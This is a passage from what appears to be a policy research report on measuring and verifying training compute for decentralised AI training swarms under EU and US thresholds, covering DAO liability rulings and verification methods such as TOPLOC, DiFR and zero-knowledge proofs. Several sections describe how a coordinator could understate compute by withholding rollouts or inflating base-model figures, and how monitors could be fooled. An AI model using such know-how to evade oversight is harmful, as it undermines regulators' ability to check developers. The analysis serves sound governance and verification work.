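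Even delivering the lawsuit was difficult. Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues (2023) report in *CFTC Brings First of Its Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* that the judge told the CFTC to serve the two founders in their role as token holders. Later that month the court accepted that the CFTC had given proper notice through the DAO's online forum and did not have to serve token holders individually, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023).

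Nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO, so the US District Court for the Northern District of California took the CFTC's factual allegations as true in its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). On those facts, the DAO was an unincorporated association, and the relevant law defines "person" to include associations. The CFTC (2023) reported that the court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the DAO and the companies hosting its website to shut the site down.

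The judgment was against the DAO, not its token holders. But in a separate administrative order, the CFTC found the founders liable for the DAO's debts as members of it. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the agency's theory that anyone who uses tokens to vote on a governance question has voluntarily joined the group. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger* (2022), one of the agency's own commissioners refused to support this approach.

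A default judgment is a weak precedent because nobody argued the other side. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer's explanation that nobody came to court to defend the DAO because doing so might have established that they were a member and made them personally liable.

### Lido DAO

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the same federal court looked more closely at membership. Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency, uses it to help validate transactions on Ethereum and keeps part of the reward. Andrew Samuels lost money on about 132 Lido tokens and sued the DAO and four investment firms that had bought tokens.

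A company that argued for dismissing the case described Lido as software that ran by itself. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because the complaint described an organisation that voted, kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they never meant to. Each partner is then liable for all the partnership's obligations, unless they have agreed otherwise.

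The judge let the claims against three of the firms continue because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took part in governing Lido. He dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little more than that the firm had bought tokens. In this preliminary ruling, the court assumed that the allegations were true and left open whether the partnership might include only the founders, or everyone who had voted.

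DL News quotes a lawyer for Andreessen Horowitz, one of the investment firms, warning that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable. The dismissal of Robot Ventures makes that reading doubtful.

### From token holders to contributors

Neither case involved AI training, so the reasoning applies to contributors only by analogy. On that analogy, INTELLECT-2's volunteers are in a safer position than Robot Ventures, because the volunteers owned no part of the model and had no vote on how Prime Intellect ran the project. Grail's miners worked for profit, but each earned its own fees rather than a share of a joint business. RL Swarm's peers had even less in common, because each had its own model.

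In the Lido case, the closest counterparts to contributors are the validators, who did the computing. Token holders chose the validators, who received 5% of the rewards. Samuels sued the investors instead. That is only modest evidence about validators' liability, because the suit was about the sale of tokens, not the computing.

Under Protocol Learning, by contrast, contributors would own the model together, earn money from it and share in its governance, which is close to California's description of a partnership. A large contributor that helped decide what the model learned would resemble the three firms that stayed in the case, while a small one that never voted would be more like Robot Ventures.

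If a court did find a partnership, the members' computing could count as that of one "person". A hundred partners who each used 0.011×10²⁶ operations would together have used 1.1×10²⁶, enough to pass the threshold in California or New York. Under joint liability, a partner with 1% of the model could then owe the whole of any penalty, though most swarms would have too little revenue to face New York's civil penalties. The rulings have no authority in Europe, where the starting point would be the Commission's example of a model that a collaborative develops.

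### When nobody crosses and when nobody can be found

The claim that "nobody is responsible" for a swarm's model can mean that the law gives no one a duty. This could happen with non-commercial hobbyists, or with a modifier who stays below the one-third criterion. A regulator could then identify every participant and still have no one to hold to the duties. Only a change in the rules, such as adding up split shares, would alter that.

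It can also mean that someone has a duty but the authorities can't reach them. Lido's founders lived in Cyprus, on a remote Australian island territory and at an unknown address. The court let Samuels notify the DAO by other means, just as the CFTC had reached Ooki DAO through its forum. These procedural solutions require no new definition of a developer.

A training swarm would leave some traces for investigators. Gensyn's standard software ties each machine's identity to an email address or another login, and an outside company stores the account keys. But the code is open, and Gensyn warns that modified versions may handle identity differently. An order like the one against Ooki DAO could take down a swarm's website, but it would not stop machines that already had the software and could find one another.

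Compute thresholds also trigger duties that require more of a defendant than the DAO cases did. A court can fine an association that never appears and order a web host to remove a page. But the EU's systemic-risk duties require continuing work on the model, which an absent defendant won't do. For a model like the one Long proposes, even with a judgment against the group as a whole, a regulator would still need to find members with enough access and influence to do that work.

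## Can an honest coordinator know the total?

An honest coordinator can calculate a reliable minimum for the contributors' compute from the rollouts they send in, but not the exact amount. Some work never reaches the coordinator, and a finished rollout doesn't show everything a machine did to produce it. A minimum is often enough to show that a model is above a threshold. It is less helpful for deciding whether a run used more than a third of the base model's compute, because the contributors' work can make up most of the run's total.

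### Counting machines or counting tokens

The European Commission accepts hardware-based estimates of training compute and parameter-based ones, which it calls "architecture-based". A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

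The Commission's architecture-based formula for large dense models gives $6P$ per training token, which covers only the weight updates. To include the rollouts, a coordinator has to add $2P$ for every token the contributors generated.

For a company with its own cluster, machines are easier to count. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method to regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't expose the model's design. But they add that it captures all the compute only when the developer directly controls the hardware.

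Suppose a hundred contributors each run one chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 14 days. At full speed they would perform 1.2×10²³ FLOP. At 10% utilisation they would perform 1.2×10²², and at 3% only 3.6×10²¹. The coordinator learns the number of chips, their type and their hours from software on the contributors' machines, but may not learn their utilisation. Even a contributor willing to report it may not know it, because developers can't currently measure a chip's utilisation separately for several programs that share it, according to Erben and colleagues.

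The coordinator can avoid these problems by counting tokens. It knows the size of the policy because it distributes the weights, and it can count the tokens in the files it receives. If a 32-billion-parameter policy generated ten billion tokens, that took at least 6.4×10²⁰ FLOP, whether it ran on gaming cards or data-centre chips. The coordinator still has to check that the right policy generated the tokens.

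The Commission lets providers choose the method "as appropriate to what is being estimated". A coordinator can therefore use the hardware-based method for its own trainer and estimate everyone else's compute by counting tokens.

### What Prime Intellect recorded

INTELLECT-2's coordinator kept fairly detailed records. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, a contributor's software detected the machine's graphics cards, memory and storage, uploaded this information to a discovery service, and registered the machine on a ledger that stored each worker's contributions. The machine then sent regular "heartbeats", short signals that it was still running. If it missed too many, the system marked it as dead and removed it from the ledger. Each file upload triggered an event on the ledger, and validators then accepted or rejected the file.

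The registrations give two of the four quantities in the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed, if the software reported them correctly. The heartbeats give only an upper limit on the running time, since a machine could send them while waiting for work. They also expired from the orchestrator's database, so the coordinator would have had to save them elsewhere to reconstruct a machine's history. Machines also sent metrics, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't specify whether these included utilisation.

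The files are much better evidence, as long as the coordinator counts tokens rather than files or rollouts. INTELLECT-2's target lengths varied fivefold, so one accepted rollout could take five times as much arithmetic as another. The coordinator must also count the rollouts it received but didn't train on, including groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. Leaving out those groups could be the largest error, and the coordinator can avoid it entirely.

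Jaghouar and colleagues do not report how many rollouts were late, rejected or abandoned, so the sizes below are assumptions about a run of this kind.

### What the token count misses

**Late and rejected rollouts** reach the coordinator, so it can count their tokens before deleting them. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the last five versions of the weights, and the system usually discarded rollouts from outdated versions. Late rollouts probably count towards the legal total. Rollouts from the wrong model are less likely to count, and $2P$ may be the wrong estimate of their compute per token, because the contributor may have run a smaller model. If 3% of rollouts are late and 1% are rejected, a coordinator that counts only accepted files misses about 4%.

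**Unfinished rollouts** are harder to measure. INTELLECT-2's contributors checked a central counter to see which training step still needed rollouts, and some machines would still have been generating them when a batch filled. In the shorter experiment, the first file arrived about 10 minutes after the weights went out, and the batch was full after about 22. Suppose every file took 10 minutes and every machine dropped its unfinished work when the batch closed. Each machine would lose about five of the 22 minutes, which would add 29% to the work in the finished files. This is close to a worst case, and a loss of 10% is more plausible, because a coordinator can let machines finish and use the results in a later step.

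Rollouts that a contributor finishes but never uploads, perhaps because a connection fails, might add another 2%. Prime Intellect could have worked out which problem a missing machine was attempting, because a formula assigned the problems, but not how much text it had generated.

It is unclear whether lost work of either kind counts in Europe, because it contributed nothing to the model. But a coordinator that relies on home computers can't fill its batches without some losses, so the lost work resembles the discarded samples that the Commission does count. California's broader wording includes lost work more easily.

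**Processing the problem** also takes $2P$ FLOP per token. A 200-token problem adds about 3% to the compute for a 6,000-token answer, or less if the machine processes the problem once for all sixteen attempts. The first time the problem is processed counts under EU rules because it is part of the forward passes that generate the data.

Repeated reading can use far more compute when the policy works as an agent, stopping to use tools between turns. A machine normally stores its intermediate results for the conversation so far, but if it runs short of memory and deletes them, it has to reread the whole conversation. Over ten turns of 1,000 tokens each, rereading before every turn would add 45,000 tokens to the 10,000 the policy wrote. The Commission's exclusion for recomputation that saves memory probably covers this rereading, but California has no such exclusion.

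**Attention** is also missing from the $2P$ formula. QwQ-32B has 64 layers and represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so attention adds about 6% to the formula's result for a 6,000-token rollout and about a third for a 32,000-token one. Attention counts like any other part of the forward pass, and the coordinator can calculate it from the lengths of the rollouts.

The Commission's guidance on when to ignore attention is misleading. According to a footnote, a provider can do so if the model has significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For a context of 32,000 tokens, that is about 2,700 parameters, which any language model exceeds. The Commission probably meant the model's width, which the original research on this approximation uses. QwQ-32B's width exceeds the limit by less than a factor of two.

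**Helper models** could cause the largest error. A contributor can speed up generation by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the policy check all the guesses in one pass. The policy keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects. This saves time because the chip fetches the policy's weights once for several tokens, but it takes more arithmetic. Suppose a helper with half a billion parameters guesses four tokens at a time, and the 32-billion-parameter policy processes five positions for every three tokens it keeps. The policy then does 67% more arithmetic than you would calculate from the finished text, and the helper adds another 2%.

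European law would probably count both amounts, since the passes generate the data and the exclusion for auxiliary models covers only their training. INTELLECT-2 (Jaghouar et al.) mentions no helper model, but miners who earn more for faster output have good reason to use one. If a quarter of the machines used one, the total would rise by about 17%.

| Work missing from a count of all uploaded tokens | Assumed addition | Counts towards 10²⁵? | Can the coordinator calculate it? |
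|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished rollouts | 10% | Unclear | No |
| Finished rollouts never uploaded | 2% | Unclear | No |
| First reading of the task | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Attention | 6% | Yes | Yes |
| Helper models on a quarter of machines | 17% | Probably | No |
| **Total** | **38%** | | |

Hypothetical cases A and B show when these omissions matter. In both, the contributors performed 1.23×10²⁴ FLOP. If that is 38% more than the coordinator calculates from the uploaded tokens, its count is 0.89×10²⁴ FLOP.

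In case B, the coordinator's count is accurate enough to determine whether the total exceeds the threshold. Adding the updates and the base model brings the total to 10.16×10²⁴ FLOP, still above the threshold. The coordinator would have to miss 41% of the contributors' computing to wrongly conclude that the total was below it.

In case A, the coordinator needs to know whether the reinforcement learning took more than a third of the base model's 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP. The true figure is 43%. The coordinator counts 1.16×10²⁴ FLOP, or 33.2%, which is just below a third. If it also counts attention and the reading of tasks, both of which it can calculate, the figure rises to 35%.

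### The 30% margin

The Commission measures its 30% margin of error from the figure the provider reports, and expects the provider to document its assumptions and the uncertainty. In case A the true amount is 29% above the coordinator's first count, so even that count would be within the margin but still give the wrong answer. The Commission's annex doesn't cover what a provider should do when the range of possible values includes the threshold.

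The margin doesn't justify reporting the minimum, because almost every omission makes the token count too low and the errors won't cancel out. A coordinator that knows this would not be using its best judgement if it added nothing for lost work or helper models.

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the base model is often the larger source of uncertainty. In case B, a 10% error in the base model's compute would be 0.9×10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the contributors' missing work. A coordinator that started from someone else's model may have no way to reduce that error.

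### Using both estimates

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers calculate both estimates and report their geometric mean (the square root of their product). In a comparison of 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. At that average difference, the geometric mean is within about 18% of each estimate, well inside the Commission's margin.

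Averaging two estimates works much less well for rollouts on other people's machines. For INTELLECT-2's ratio of generation to updating, the geometric mean of the reported 4.5 and the token-based minimum of one third is 1.2, but there is no particular reason to think the true ratio was near that. Averaging helps when both estimates are roughly right, but it can't correct a hardware estimate that ignores a large difference in utilisation.

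Erben and colleagues also suggest using the hardware figure as a ceiling, which works better for a swarm. Running at full speed for 14 days, the hundred chips in the earlier example could have performed at most 1.2×10²³ FLOP. If they had generated rollouts for a model built on QwQ-32B, the total would still have been far below 10²⁵. The coordinator could be confident of that without knowing the chips' utilisation, as long as it knew their number and type.

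### BOINC's experience with credit

Volunteer science projects have dealt with a similar problem for more than twenty years. BOINC is free software from the University of California, Berkeley, that lets people donate computer time to research. *A brief history of BOINC* (Anderson, 2022) reports that about 50 projects have used it, on millions of computers. BOINC rewards volunteers with "credit", an estimate of the FLOP they have performed.

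At first, each volunteer's machine calculated its own credit claim by running a speed test and multiplying the result by the processor time it had spent (Anderson, *BOINC*, 2004). This is essentially the hardware-based method. To discourage cheating, a project could send the same job to several machines and grant each of them the average or the lowest of the claims that came with correct results.

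That protection required duplicate work. In *Credit Claimed vs Granted*, a moderator of Rosetta@home, a project that predicts the shapes of proteins, wrote that repeating jobs just to verify credit would have wasted computing power. The moderator was defending the system that Rosetta@home had introduced in August 2006. Cureseekers~Kristof (2006), in *New Crediting system*, quotes the project's description of it. Staff ran each type of job on a separate test project, calculated the average credit per finished protein model, and granted volunteers that amount for every model they returned.

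Another volunteer in the same discussion explained that the aim was to stop relying on speeds that people could "tweak". In *How to fake out the new credit system*, a volunteer who had modified their claims reported that the old system granted those claims in full, while the new one gave credit only for completed work.

BOINC now supports fixed credit per job or per repetition of a calculation (*BOINC*, 2019). Counting tokens applies the same principle, because each token takes a roughly predictable amount of arithmetic. For less predictable jobs, the server still calculates credit from the machine's reported running time and peak speed, then adjusts it using averages for that machine and program. The adjustment is necessary because a program's efficiency can differ by a factor of two between ordinary processors, and by more between graphics chips.

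The adjusted system could still be abused because it used reported running times. In *CreditNew based on CPU time*, yoyo (2021) reports that some volunteers ran jobs meant for eight processor cores on a single core. The jobs took longer and earned more credit, and after one or two of them the volunteers re-registered the machine as a new one.

BOINC's server-granted credit is a good precedent for counting results instead of machine time, but it doesn't account for lost work. Projects normally grant credit only for completed jobs, so the total omits many that volunteers started but never returned. One exception was Climateprediction.net, whose jobs could take six months on some computers. Anderson's team let those machines upload intermediate results and earn partial credit.

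A coordinator could adapt this idea by having each machine send a running count of the tokens it has processed, including those in unfinished rollouts and rejected guesses. The coordinator would again rely on contributors' reports, but for much less of the total. In the example above, about a fifth of the contributors' computing is work that only they can report, and the coordinator can calculate the rest from the files.

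## Can an outsider check the total without trusted logs?

An outsider can often confirm that a training run used at least a certain amount of computing, but rarely that it used no more. Developers designed the existing checks on rollouts to confirm that claimed work was done, because a contributor who earns rewards gains by claiming work it never did. A developer near a compute threshold gains by leaving work out, and checking every item it reports won't reveal what it omitted.

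### Declared and undeclared work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work the same way in their plan for checking agreements between states. One task is to confirm that declared uses of AI chips were as described. The other is to confirm there were no undeclared uses, which includes looking for hidden data centres and large decentralised collections of chips.

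In hypothetical case B, the base model and the updates took 9.27×10²⁴ FLOP and the contributors' rollouts took another 1.23×10²⁴. If the coordinator gives an auditor only 59% of the rollouts, the apparent total falls just below 10²⁵ FLOP, even though every file the auditor sees is genuine and passes every test.

A minimum can still settle some cases. If the auditor receives enough genuine rollouts to take the total past 10²⁵, the model is over the threshold. But checks on declared work can't show that a model has stayed below the threshold, because other work may not have been declared.

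In one situation, a developer gains by overstating compute. An outside modifier normally becomes a provider in the EU only if its work exceeds a third of the base model's compute, so a larger figure for the base model helps the modifier stay under that threshold. In case A, if the coordinator claimed 4.6×10²⁴ FLOP for the base model instead of 3.5×10²⁴, its own 1.5×10²⁴ would drop from 43% of the base model's compute to just under a third. A regulator would then want proof that the claimed pre-training happened.

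Proof of work can also show that no work was left out if the auditor knows how much computing was possible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", with which a developer could prove that it had not trained a model above some threshold. The developer would show that its data centres' workloads added up to their full capacity and that none of them belonged to such a run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would accept an account of a large enough share of the chip-hours. An open run like INTELLECT-2 has no fixed capacity to compare with, because anyone with a suitable machine can join.

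### How TOPLOC checks a rollout

INTELLECT-2's validators relied on TOPLOC, a method from Prime Intellect's own researchers. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use a by-product of generation. Before a language model picks its next token, its last layer produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The smallest model they tested, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, produces 4,096 numbers per token. They depend on the weights and on all the text so far, so they are hard to predict without running the model. The check has four steps:

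1. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's software selects the 128 largest values in the hidden state and notes their positions. Large values vary least between chips.
2. It encodes these values and positions as a polynomial, a formula that passes through all 128 points. The contributor submits the formula with the text, which commits it to those values.
3. The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the policy. It already has every token, so it can process them all in one pass instead of one at a time.
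4. It compares its own hidden states with the submitted values. A computer stores each value somewhat like scientific notation, as digits and a scale. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 scales differ, or if the digits differ too much on average.

The check needs some tolerance because chips add numbers in different orders, and rounding then gives honest machines slightly different results.

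Each formula takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the hidden states. A 6,000-token rollout would need about 48 kilobytes of proof. On the high estimate of INTELLECT-2's size, the proofs for every rollout the trainer used would take about 92 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Ong and colleagues found no false alarms or missed alterations across three models, two types of chip and several software configurations. At most 28 of the 128 scales differed between honest machines. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, at least 67 differed, and when they substituted another model, at least 125 did. They chose the thresholds after examining the honest results, which partly explains the lack of false alarms. The wide gap between honest and altered runs is better evidence that the method works.

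Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues report only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and they expect difficulty detecting slight updates to a model's weights. Successive policies in reinforcement learning differ by such updates, so TOPLOC may not show which recent policy a contributor used. The version used matters for the quality of training but hardly affects the FLOP count, since every version is the same size.

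### INTELLECT-2's checks

Creating TOPLOC proofs slowed INTELLECT-2's contributors by only about 1%. Jaghouar and colleagues report that validators could check a rollout up to 100 times faster than a contributor could generate it, and that validators saved more time by checking a random sample instead of every rollout.

TOPLOC alone can't show how a contributor chose its tokens, so the validators also ran several simpler tests:

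- **Termination.** Long rollouts cost more to generate, which gives contributors a reason to stop early. A rollout had to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the policy gave a probability above 0.1.
- **Sampling.** If a smaller model had written the text, the policy would have found many of the tokens surprisingly unlikely. Validators looked for this pattern in the probabilities.
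- **Task selection.** Validators recalculated which problems the contributor should have received.
- **Values and format.** Rewards had to fall within a plausible range, and the trainer had to be able to load the file.

All of these tests protect the coordinator from contributors who do too little work or the wrong work, but none protects a regulator from the coordinator. Prime Intellect ran the validators itself, so an outsider would have to trust its results or repeat the checks.

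Repeating them would require the policy from each round. At 62 GB per policy, storing all 350 rounds in the high estimate would take about 22 terabytes, which is affordable for a company but more than the run's relay servers were set up to keep. Validation is faster than generation but needs about as many FLOP, so checking every rollout in case B would take another 1.23×10²⁴ FLOP.

Random checks take much less work and are good at catching contributors who fake files. If a contributor fakes one file in ten, ten checks have a 65% chance of catching them. But even checking every submitted file would not reveal one that the coordinator withheld.

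### What a valid proof implies about FLOP

A valid TOPLOC proof is good evidence that someone ran the policy over the text at least once. One pass over a 6,000-token rollout with a 32-billion-parameter policy takes about 3.8×10¹⁴ FLOP.

A method like TOPLOC does not show that the policy wrote the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods proofs of "reconstructability", because a contributor could obtain the text in some other way and run the policy over it afterwards. This weakness matters less for counting compute. The policy has done about the same arithmetic either way, so the minimum still holds. If a smaller model wrote a first draft, the true amount is higher.

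An auditor should count identical rollouts only once, because a contributor could compute one and submit it several times. A smaller model might also imitate the policy's hidden states closely enough to pass, though Ong and colleagues think this is unlikely, except perhaps when the larger model is under-trained. The proof therefore gives a fairly secure minimum but no maximum, because a finished rollout contains no evidence of rejected guesses or unfinished attempts.

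### Newer checks on rollouts

Karvonen and colleagues developed two alternatives to TOPLOC, called Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR. Models normally choose each token partly at random. In Token-DiFR, the contributor and the validator use the same *seed*, the number from which a computer derives its random choices. An honest contributor's tokens should then match the validator's almost exactly, and in the tests over 98% did. Token-DiFR distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed hidden states as TOPLOC does, needed only two tokens and sent 25–75% less data than existing methods.

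The shared seed makes Token-DiFR better than TOPLOC at showing that the policy chose the text. When the researchers allowed for differences between types of chip, it was less reliable and, for one of the three models, missed the smallest deviations. This is a concern for a swarm of varied home machines. Its success at detecting 4-bit weights is more useful for quality control than for compute thresholds, because using fewer bits per weight makes generation cheaper without reducing the number of operations.

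Gensyn's *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) has two or more providers run the same program. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step at which they diverged, then the first operation within that step that gave different results. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee always accepts the correct result if at least one provider is honest, but accepts a wrong one if all of them are dishonest.

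Verde requires every machine to produce identical numbers, so Gensyn wrote software that fixes the order of the arithmetic. The software slowed a small Llama model by around 60% on one type of chip. Verde also requires at least two providers to run the whole job. If a coordinator ran every rollout twice, the contributors' hardware records would show twice as much work, though the second copy would add nothing to the model. Verde cannot check a job that the coordinator never declares.

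### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. Nobody has to repeat the calculation, and the proof's security depends on mathematics instead of a trusted validator. However, producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

Proving time has fallen quickly. Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming a separate proof for every token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives about 13 minutes for one proof covering a 2,048-token pass.

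Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports a proof for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the size of INTELLECT-2's policy. Proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and cost about 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving all the rollouts in the high estimate for INTELLECT-2 would cost about $180,000 and take a hundred cards about a month. That is expensive for such a small run, but no longer out of the question.

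Sable also requires contributors to run a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. This version's most likely next token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time. A coordinator would therefore have to adopt this version for generating rollouts, and someone would have to prepare one for each new policy. Sable's main proof isn't fully zero-knowledge, because it reveals some information about the calculation, but this matters little for a project that publishes its weights.

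Proofs that take less computation can give a weaker minimum. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the model's normal software unchanged and proves only a random sample of the model's calculations. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in each category and still pass. According to Song, the proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which chip performed it. The proof could support a minimum for the model's total but couldn't show which contributor did the work.

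### Proofs of training

Proofs of training come closer to establishing completeness. If an auditor could verify that each set of weights followed from the one before, from the base model to the released model, there would be nowhere to hide an extra update. The auditor would then know both the minimum and the maximum number of updates. The coordinator also couldn't omit a rollout that the trainer used, because the next set of weights would come out differently without it.

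An outsider still could not detect discarded rollouts, because they would leave no mark on the weights. On very hard tasks, this could hide 85% of the generated work, even though that work counts towards the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The two claims therefore differ little for updates but still differ for rollouts.

No one can yet verify a large training run without trusted logs. Under Proof-of-Learning, a method from 2021, developers save intermediate versions of the model, and a verifier repeats the segments in which the weights changed most. The later Proof-of-Training-Data tests whether each saved version has memorised the data it supposedly just learned from. Arun and colleagues consider both methods suitable perhaps only for low-value work. They warn that neither has rigorous security guarantees and that researchers have since demonstrated many practical attacks.

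Cryptographic proofs of training are more secure but very slow. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of a limited form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes a faster design for pre-training. The developer would commit in advance to its data, starting weights and training procedure, and then publish short fingerprints of its intermediate results. An independent device would record traffic between the machines, since a developer could otherwise invent a consistent set of fingerprints for training that never happened. The auditor would ask for proofs of randomly chosen steps.

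Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, excluding the cost of the proofs, and that a working version is about three years away. They have not built the complete system, and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. Putting a trusted recording device on every contributor's home network would also be impractical.

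### Evidence from outside the run

Other evidence doesn't depend on proving each calculation, but each kind has its own limits.

| Evidence | Whose word it replaces | Reaches home machines? | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rollouts | The coordinator's count, with the auditor's | Yes, if the coordinator received and published the rollouts | A minimum |
| Cloud records | The customer's, with the cloud company's | No | A maximum for the rented machines |
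| Signed hardware records | The machine owner's, with the chip maker's | Only if the card has the feature | A maximum for the recorded machines, and a minimum if the records identify the run |
| Performance | The developer's claim, with a comparison to other models | Yes, indirectly | Grounds for suspicion, but no firm limit |

### Published rollouts as an audit trail

If a coordinator published every rollout with its proof, anyone could count the tokens and calculate a minimum for the total. The coordinator might argue that public data doesn't count towards the EU threshold, but the evidence would still exist. INTELLECT-2 reports that all its code and data were released, but its more detailed list includes only the model, the tasks and the checking programs, not the rollouts.

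INTELLECT-2's design would help an auditor notice some missing files. The formula that assigned problems to a machine used the number of files the machine had already submitted in the current step. If an auditor had a machine's first, second and fourth files, the problems in the fourth would show that the third was missing. This wouldn't reveal files missing from the end of a sequence, or a machine whose files were all missing.

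Payments could reveal more because contributors and coordinators have opposing interests. A coordinator near a threshold wants a low total, but a paid contributor loses money if its work is left out of the record. Coordinators may also pay for valid rollouts that the trainer later discards, which a proof of training would miss. INTELLECT-2 recorded contributions on a ledger outside the cluster that hosted most of its other systems. If other parties keep copies of such a ledger that the coordinator can't alter, an auditor could compare them with the published files. The ledger would not cover unpaid volunteers or the coordinator's own machines.

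Contributors are also potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their six layers of verification, and note that the programmes' effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A coordinator that recruits a thousand strangers has little reason to expect their loyalty. But each contributor can report only its own share, so an auditor would need to hear from many of them.

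An auditor could also estimate the discarded work without any log. Suppose the coordinator publishes its tasks, its filtering rule and a few saved policies. The auditor could choose 1,000 tasks at random and have a saved policy attempt each one sixteen times. With 6,000-token answers and a 32-billion-parameter policy, this would take about 6×10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the run's compute. If 15% of these groups of attempts passed the filter, the true share would probably be between 13% and 17%, which means the contributors generated roughly six to eight groups for each one the trainer used. This estimate would miss late or abandoned work, but it would expose a coordinator that claimed to have discarded almost nothing.

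### Cloud records

Cloud companies already collect much of the data that a regulator would need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that billing information and basic technical data can show how much computing a customer used, and probably what kind of work it did, without access to the customer's code or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable now. Their main limitation is that each company sees only its own machines, and nobody combines the companies' records.

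A cloud company could warn a regulator when a customer approaches a threshold, but each rollout contributor in case B used only about one eight-thousandth of 10²⁵ FLOP. Unless the cloud companies knew which customers were contributing to the same run, none of them would have a reason to issue a warning. In SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect also rented out chips for its own project, so the cloud company reporting the compute could also be the coordinator.

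The maximum calculated from billing records may be far above the compute actually used. If the contributors' chips in case A ran at 3% of their peak speed, an auditor who knew only the chips' type and rental time would still have to allow for full speed, or about 4.1×10²⁵ FLOP, so billing records alone couldn't prove that the model was below the threshold.

### Rollouts look like ordinary use

Several verification tools look for signs of training, but a contributor's machine that generates rollouts may show none. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from power use, network traffic and similar data with 95% accuracy when the customer isn't trying to hide it. But generating rollouts looks like answering users' questions, so a regulator counting rollouts would also have to examine ordinary use of AI models.

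*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how well such monitoring can work and why it suits rollouts poorly. Kimpson attached a sensor to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded its readings during normal use of a language model. A program then flagged any readings that differed. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

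The experiment used a very small model and an operator who did not adapt to the monitor. The method also requires physical access and an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that a corrupted recording could make the monitor miss training without raising an alarm. Even a perfect version would probably classify a rollout as permitted, because it learned to accept token generation as normal activity.

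Limits on network speed have a similar weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into small groups whose outside connections are too slow to share the trainer's corrections. That could prevent groups from updating a model together. But contributors who only generate rollouts don't share corrections, so the limit might not stop them.

### Hardware that signs its own records

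A chip could count its own operations and sign the count with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read or copy. An auditor would then rely on the chip maker instead of the owner. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but Ansari warns that its designers meant them for finding faults and that an owner may be able to tamper with them. A secure version would need new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, then another four years before enough chips had it.

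This would be of little use for gaming cards that people already own. A signed total from a newer card would also include its owner's other work. To separate one project's rollouts from that work, the auditor would need the card to record which model it was running.

Reliable counters would let an inspector account for the compute used within a data centre, where the inspector can count the chips. For an open run, the coordinator would need signed records from every machine that could have contributed, including machines that never joined. A closed run with a fixed list of registered chips would be easier to check, though the auditor would still need a way to detect unlisted chips.

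### Comparing performance with declared compute

A regulator could also compare a model's test scores with those of models with similar declared compute. If the model did much better, its developer might have left some compute out of the declaration. This check works wherever the computing took place, including in people's homes.

The comparison is too imprecise to measure rollouts. INTELLECT-2 improved so little on its base model that an outsider would have found it almost impossible to tell from its results if the contributors' entire share had been left out. Small amounts of compute can also have large effects, as in Tülu's preference tuning. A developer that trains on another model's solutions, such as those in SYNTHETIC-2, may get an unusually good score without hiding anything.

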